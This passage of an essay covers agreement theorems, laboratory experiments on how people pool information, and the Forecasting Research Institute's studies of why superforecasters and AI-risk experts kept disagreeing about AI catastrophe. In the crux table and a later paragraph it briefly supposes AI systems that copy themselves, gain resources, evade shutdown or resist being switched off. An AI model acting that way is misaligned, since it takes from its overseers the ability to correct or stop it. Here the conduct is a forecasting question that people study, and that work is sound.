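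If both parties meet the condition, they agree within ε on all but a fraction δ of patients after at most 1/(δε²) rounds. This equals Aaronson's limit and holds for a similar reason, so 64 rounds are enough to get within 25 points on three patients out of four. When a party that meets the condition moves away from the last number it heard, it reduces the average squared error by the average squared size of the move. Longer conversations therefore end in more accurate predictions, and the number of large moves is limited because the error can't fall below zero.

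The parties don't have to state probabilities. The doctor can name the treatment she would choose, and the model can reply with the one it rates best. They agree when each rates the other's choice nearly as good as their own, meaning within ε on a scale where the worst possible result is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. This takes at most 1/(δε) rounds, or 16 in the example above, however many diagnoses are possible.

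Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that meets the condition in conversation with anyone. It is harder to ensure that the human meets it too. A doctor who sees thousands of patients could check whether her past predictions do. But the protocol, like *Collaborative Prediction*, which also does without a common prior, can't help with a catastrophe that has no precedent.

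### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can meet some of the theorems' requirements. They can give everyone the same prior by showing them the urns the evidence will come from, and they can pay people to state their true probabilities. But they can't make people confident in each other's reasoning.

McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, compared people's behavior with a model of ideal Bayesians. Each subject started with private information and acted on it, the experimenters published a statistic summarizing everyone's actions, and everyone updated and acted again. In theory, ideal Bayesians would continue until they had pooled all their information. The subjects roughly followed the model but pooled only part of what they knew.

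In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) tried to find out why people fail to learn from each other. They ran eight sessions, each with six students, who had to work out which of four urns the experimenters had picked. Each urn had two compartments, one with red and green balls and the other with white and black. In each compartment, one color outnumbered the other three to one. Students bet on one of two pairs of urns, and the right pair depended on the combination of majority colors. As in the puzzle of the two fair coins, a clue about one compartment is useless without a clue about the other.

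Each student privately saw one ball from the red-and-green compartment. Everyone then watched 14 more draws, and in half of the trials all 14 came from the white-and-black compartment. By the end of those trials, the students would usually be almost certain about that compartment. A student who had seen a red ball should then be about 75% sure of one pair of urns, and a student who had seen a green ball about 75% sure of the other. The public draws had therefore moved their beliefs further apart, as the theory predicts.

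Finally, the students saw the group's total bets and could bet once more. If all six reasoned well and trusted the others to do so, their disagreement should have disappeared. Suppose four had seen red and two green. Their combined private evidence would favor one pair by 9 to 1, so all six should give that pair a probability of 90%.

A sizable minority kept their opposing views. On average, students gave their own information more than twice as much weight as that of the other five. In this example, a student who counts her own ball twice would end up at 96% if it was red and 75% if it was green.

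The average combines two kinds of student. In about 20% of cases, students favored one pair of urns after the first ball, though that ball gave no evidence for either pair, and this share didn't fall with practice. Those who made this error later gave their own information more than ten times the weight of other people's. The rest gave their own only 50% more weight, a difference that could be due to chance. Andreoni and Mylovanov note that Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis of a different kind of experiment also found that people give their own information about twice the weight they should.

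The students' skepticism about the others was partly justified, since some of them were betting badly. But the students discounted information only when it reached them through other people's bets, and gave it its proper weight when they could see the balls themselves. This favors sharing evidence, although the experiment was a hard test for posteriors because the students saw only a total for the whole group and could respond only once.

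People who do take each other's numbers seriously can still go wrong. Linardi (2017), in *Accounting for noise in the microfoundations of information aggregation*, added random errors to the calculations in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's dialogue and found that two people sometimes end up no closer to the pooled posterior than their common prior was. The pair who mixed up the odds of their uneven dice did even worse. Linardi also developed a way to rank situations in advance by how much error the dialogue can tolerate.

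Errors can also be systematic. In Oprea and Yuksel's (2021) *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, subjects estimated how well they had done on an IQ test compared with others, a question on which people tend to flatter themselves. Partway through, each began to see the changing estimates of someone with a similar score. Subjects responded very unevenly to each other's beliefs, and their bias became much worse. Objective public signals did not have this effect.

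Both experiments with a direct comparison therefore found that people use evidence better than they use other people's opinions. But the evidence was unusually simple, since everyone who knows what is in the urns can agree on what a red ball means.

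## What forecasters of AI risk did when they exchanged views

Disputes about AI catastrophe have no equivalent of urns whose contents everyone accepts. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about this risk, for weeks or months, and recorded how far their probabilities moved. In both studies, participants exchanged arguments and evidence as well as numbers. The results show how much disagreement can remain when people are free to share both posteriors and likelihood ratios and to explain their reasoning at length. They can't show which kind of report works better, because neither study limited one group to posteriors and another to likelihood ratios.

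### Four months in a tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters or experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its four stages were designed to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first forecast in private and later argued in teams on an online platform. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and that the winners received cash prizes.

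These were the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First private forecasts | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 points | 13 |
| End of the tournament | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 points | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points, but only because the experts lowered their forecasts. The superforecasters spent months hearing from people whose forecasts were about twelve times as high as theirs, and ended up lowering their own slightly. Karger doesn't put much weight on the experts' change. They may have been reacting to the news, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time.

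Karger followed the discussions as they happened and noticed two kinds of exchange. In one, an expert based a forecast on the estimate in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Those arguments made no progress. In the other, someone pointed out a key fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate changed the forecast. Karger's observation is an organizer's impression, not a count, but it fits the laboratory finding that people make better use of evidence than of other people's opinions.

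### Eight weeks on one question

Some critics of the tournament thought participants had not engaged with each other enough, or that the experts were the wrong ones. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a second study, in April and May 2023, that tried to address both criticisms. The institute recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. They considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

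The skeptics began by reading essays that argued for taking AI risk seriously. Both groups posted their forecasts and reasons on a forum and criticized each other's. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. Most of the skeptics also questioned AI risk experts from organizations including DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

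The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. In odds, the concerned group's median was 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

The discussion achieved even less than this small movement suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning something about the case for risk itself, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered theirs. The skeptics' median rose, while their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

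Opponents in other fields don't always change their views much either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had collaborated on research with someone they disagreed with. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, each about a possible event. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened.

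These answers imply likelihood ratios. If a skeptic would move from 0.1% to 1% after some event, her odds would rise about tenfold, so her likelihood ratio for the event is about 10. The table applies this calculation to the median answers, starting from 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the skeptics. The results are rough because the medians come from different people.

| If this happened by 2030 | Concerned: new estimate | Concerned: likelihood ratio | Skeptics: new estimate | Skeptics: likelihood ratio |
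|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 40% | 2 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| Superforecasters become more worried about AI | 28% | 1.2 | 1% | 10 |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 6% | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1 |

Both groups would double their odds after a war between major powers. They disagree about how to treat the other three events.

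The ratio of 1 for the tests hides a disagreement within the concerned group. Some would take the result as a sign that dangerous AI was closer than they had thought. Others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time. All the same, Rosenberg and colleagues found that this question would do more than any other with an answer by 2030 to bring pairs of opponents together. Their main example is a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

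| | Estimate now | Chance that testers find these abilities | Estimate if they do | Estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They are now 22.7 points apart. If the testers find the abilities, the gap will grow to about 30 points, and if they don't, it will shrink to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts of the test result into a single probability of 22%. On that figure, the expected gap is 21.7 points, which is one point smaller than today's. (They give a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%, based on a logarithmic measure of disagreement.)

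The best question that 22 people could find in two months narrowed the expected gap by only one point, partly because of arithmetic. Yael can't expect the test to change her estimate on average, just as a doctor can't expect a test to lower her estimate that a patient has flu. Yael's two possible estimates after the test, 30.5% and 19.4%, average 22.9% when weighted by the chances she gives them. If Blake agreed with her that the chance of a positive result was 31.5%, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. A question can narrow the expected gap in percentage points only if the two people disagree about how likely each answer is.

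Blake and Yael disagree about that, but Blake's estimate would hardly change whatever the testers found. The median skeptic's estimate would rise much more, from 0.1% to 1%, but the skeptic thinks there is only a 1% chance of that happening. Anyone at 0.1% has to think large increases unlikely, because giving more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% would already put their current estimate above 0.1%.

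The one-point figure also applies to a single question. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together, which could change their forecasts much more than any single event would.

### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts had also given higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the scores that language models reached on three standard tests.

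The experts assigned each of these four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But the results are far from conditionally independent, because all four depend on how fast AI improved, so the real ratio may not be much higher than the ratio for a single result.

These results are also evidence about the speed of progress, which is only part of the dispute about danger. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Participants who had forecast well in the short run were as worried about long-run risks as those who had forecast badly,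 so an outsider can't use the scores to decide whose estimate for 2100 to believe.

Public evidence has since narrowed some disagreements about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the latest results from a panel it surveys regularly. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap.

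On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Both groups give an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI can outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. The median superforecaster also expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

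This panel isn't the group that met in 2023, and the June 2026 results don't include a probability of extinction. Agreement about what AI will be able to do also doesn't guarantee agreement about the danger. In 2023, the skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%, but their probabilities of catastrophe were still 20 percentage points apart.

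People can accept the same test result and still disagree about what will follow from it. Because of such disagreements, METR (2025), an organization that tests AI models, ran a pilot survey with the institute. The survey asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect if AI progress sped up in various ways.

### Did they lack time or understanding?

The 2023 study gives fairly good evidence that the forecasters did not keep disagreeing merely because they had talked too little. At the end, the institute asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of the other's case mostly matched the other group's own. Karger sees no sign that spending 1,000 hours on the question would have led people to agree, though nobody has tried it.

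The summaries had at least one important gap, which a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own account noticed. The concerned group began its case by saying that humanity will survive only if many things go right, and the skeptics' summary left this out. The skeptics' own main argument was the reverse, that humanity will die out only if many things go wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, who said that skeptics tend to multiply the chances of all the steps needed for extinction, which makes extinction look unlikely. Teshi and many others in the concerned group instead multiply the chances of all the steps needed for survival, which makes survival look less likely. Even so, the concerned group's final median left an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A person can follow each step of the other side's argument without understanding why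 it starts where it does.

### Were they answering different questions?

The institute defined existential catastrophe precisely, but much of the disagreement depends on how bad an outcome has to be to count, and by when. The two groups came much closer together on broader questions:

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
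| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| The same outcomes within a thousand years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

The concerned group expected most of the danger to come before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole thousand years. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. So two people who trade probabilities of "doom" without giving a date could seem to agree while disagreeing about when it would happen.

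People also differ in how they use small numbers. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events and asked again. This time the median was one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. As Karger says, they may have been badly calibrated, or may only have meant that the risk was very low.

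The institute hadn't tried this on superforecasters or experts when Karger described it in 2024, so nobody knew how much of the gap between 0.12% and 20% came from the same problem. That problem can't easily explain the whole gap, because the groups also gave very different dates and disagreed by 31 points about the deaths of most of humanity.

People can also interpret the same hypothetical question differently. If asked what they would think after an AI resisted being shut down, one person might imagine a model defying a powerful government, and another a model that meets the definition only on a technicality. They could therefore report different likelihood ratios but respond in the same way to the actual event. More thought can also change the answers. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would have gone to 37% if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people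 in two separate events by 2030. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting point.

### Did they have enough reason to be accurate?

It will be decades before anyone can score the forecasts for 2100, and if the worst of them come true, no one may be left to do so. The institute paid the 2023 participants by the hour rather than for the accuracy of their forecasts about catastrophe.

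Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the lack of movement in the tournament would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is a long way off. They suspect that this tendency matters. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

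However, honest people with different priors might produce the same pattern. Forecasters share plenty of data about next year's AI models and almost none about 2100, so differences in their priors should matter most for questions about the distant future.

Karger and colleagues also found that these participants overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run, so they lacked the common knowledge of each other's posteriors that Aumann's theorem requires. Announcing their probabilities would correct this mistake, but the 2023 participants could read each other's forecasts on the forum and still disagreed.

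### Whose opinion counts as evidence?

The participants distrusted each other's reasoning much more than each other's honesty. Nine skeptics considered what they would do if well-known AI safety researchers became much less worried, and seven said they wouldn't change their estimates. One, with the alias Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". But most people in both groups said they were satisfied with their opponents, so personal hostility doesn't explain much.

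The same skeptics would raise their odds about tenfold if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would cut its odds by about four fifths if the safety researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants would take such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared. Forecasters are therefore willing to learn from a posterior alone, as Hanson and Cowen recommend, if it comes from someone whose judgment they trust. But they gave little or no weight to the posteriors of the people they were talking to.

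Each side can give reasons for distrusting the other. Another reader of the institute's account argued that the concerned group should be troubled by its failure to persuade people chosen for their good forecasting records. People who warn that AI is about to destroy humanity have a motive to believe it, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. A superforecaster would lose little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, and they later predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did.

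### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups began with different priors and that discussion gave them little new evidence. The skeptics based their prior on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans spread across the continents.

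If that were the whole explanation, the two groups would disagree about catastrophe but agree about how strongly each new event counted for or against it. They do agree about a war between major powers. For the tests of AI's abilities and the opinions of safety researchers, though, their likelihood ratios differ by a factor of five or ten. The participants therefore seem to have differed both in their priors and in what they accept as evidence, which would explain why two months of sharing arguments did so little. (Aumann's common prior would rule out both differences.)

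The concerned group was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real AI systems. A reader objected that this may not be a general difference in outlook. The concerned participants would be consistent, rightly or wrongly, if they trusted long theoretical arguments on most subjects, but if they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record favors the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether the same people divide the same way in other debates, and whether those who trust such arguments make better forecasts.
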